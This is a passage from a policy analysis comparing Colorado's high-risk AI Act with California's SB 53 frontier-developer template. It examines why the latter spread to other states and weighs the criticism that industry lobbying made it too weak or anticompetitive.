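| Signed | May 2024 | September 2025 |
| Who has to comply | Developers of high-risk AI and the businesses that use it | A small number of frontier developers |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents |
| How new the duty was | Most of the businesses had never done such assessments | Leading developers already published frameworks |
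| Governor at the signing | Had reservations and asked legislators to improve it | Called it a blueprint for other states |
| In force | Never, in its original form | Since January 2026 |
| Elsewhere | Virginia passed a version; the governor vetoed it | New York and Illinois enacted versions |

The number of businesses covered probably mattered most. Hospitals, banks, landlords and employers have lobbyists in every state capital, and the Colorado model gave them all reason to worry. SB 53 imposes no duties on a typical state's businesses, so it attracts little local support but also little opposition.

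Colorado's law also had no record of compliance. A legislator in another state who proposed SB 53's text in 2026 could say that OpenAI and Anthropic were already obeying it. Nobody could say that about the Colorado AI Act, because Colorado kept changing its effective date and then changed the law itself. Businesses could reasonably complain that they didn't know what "reasonable care" would require, and no court or regulator had told them. SB 53's requirements are easier for a large frontier developer to understand, because the developer writes the framework it has to follow.

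Coordination among legislators doesn't explain the difference, since the sponsors of both kinds of bill worked across state lines. Partisanship may explain some of it. SB 53's text has gone only to Democratic governors, and nobody knows whether Youngkin would have signed it. If he had signed the high-risk bill, the Colorado model would have reached a second state in about ten months. The contrast between the two templates would then look much weaker, at least until Colorado repealed the original.

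The high-risk model still has some legislative support. New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill, S 1169, and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026. Virginia has moved toward a different approach with a 2026 law, HB 797, which requires a legislative commission to study independent organizations that would check AI systems against best-practice standards.

### Is the frontier template too friendly to large developers?

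Companies' acceptance of SB 53 helped it spread, but critics see that acceptance as evidence that the law is too weak. Politico reported that California and New York passed their laws after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, and that the laws largely reflected the company's preferences. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that California weakened its bill after industry lobbying. Nathan Calvin of Encode accuses OpenAI of consistently working to weaken both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor. OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

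Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues had particular success through the governors' offices. His claim is consistent with Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's replacement of most of the RAISE Act. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder engineers his decisions. Lehane's claim and the denial could both be true, because a governor who worries about losing AI companies may reach the position their lobbyists want without taking instructions from them.

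Technology companies also spend money on elections. A political action committee network funded in part by OpenAI's president spent well over $1 million against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor when he ran for Congress, and committees backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races, according to Politico. Legislators considering stricter AI bills are almost certainly aware of this spending.

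So the companies had influence, and the enacted laws are weaker than the sponsors' first drafts. That doesn't mean a stronger text could have become law. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, but the governor had vetoed it. For people who wanted public safety frameworks in 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been another veto.

Illinois is the best evidence against the claim that companies will accept only a weak template. Its legislature added yearly independent audits, and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed. Calvin's surprise at this is stronger evidence than the company's own account, because he had every reason to be suspicious. But developers will choose and pay the auditors, the duty doesn't start until 2028, and OpenAI has resisted the more frequent evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate wants. The endorsement therefore shows that companies will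 accept some additions, but not that they would accept an expensive one.

Other critics worry that the template protects large developers from competition. Engine argues that shared frontier rules may suit the biggest companies but "should worry everyone else", because start-ups build their products on the models that the rules cover. A start-up that sells a legal research tool running on an OpenAI model has nothing to file under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model itself. The law could still affect it if OpenAI raised its prices, released models later or added new terms to its contracts. Writing the required documents costs too little to change prices much. A law that delayed releases would hurt the start-up more, but none of the three states has passed one.

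Among the companies the laws cover, fixed costs favor the largest. If complying with three states' laws cost $3 million a year, a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 0.6% of its revenue, while one with $20 billion would pay 0.015%. The larger developer would have a real advantage, but one this small would hardly determine who can compete.

The two criticisms are also hard to reconcile, because SB 53 can't easily be both too weak to require much and a serious barrier to entry. Each requirement added to answer the first criticism, such as the Illinois audit, slightly strengthens the second. Legislators can limit this effect by keeping the revenue threshold, which lets them require more of the largest developers while requiring little of others.

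Private lawsuits may be a better test of company influence than audits. Politico reported that privacy advocates widely saw the near-identical state privacy laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because people can't sue over violations. The trade association praised the lack of a right to sue in Nebraska's chatbot law. The frontier AI laws also leave civil penalties to the attorney general and give people harmed by a model no new right to sue its developer. Legislatures can pass AI laws with a right to sue, as Oregon did with its chatbot law. If a state added that right to SB 53's text, the developers' response would reveal much more about the limits of their support than their endorsement of an audit did.
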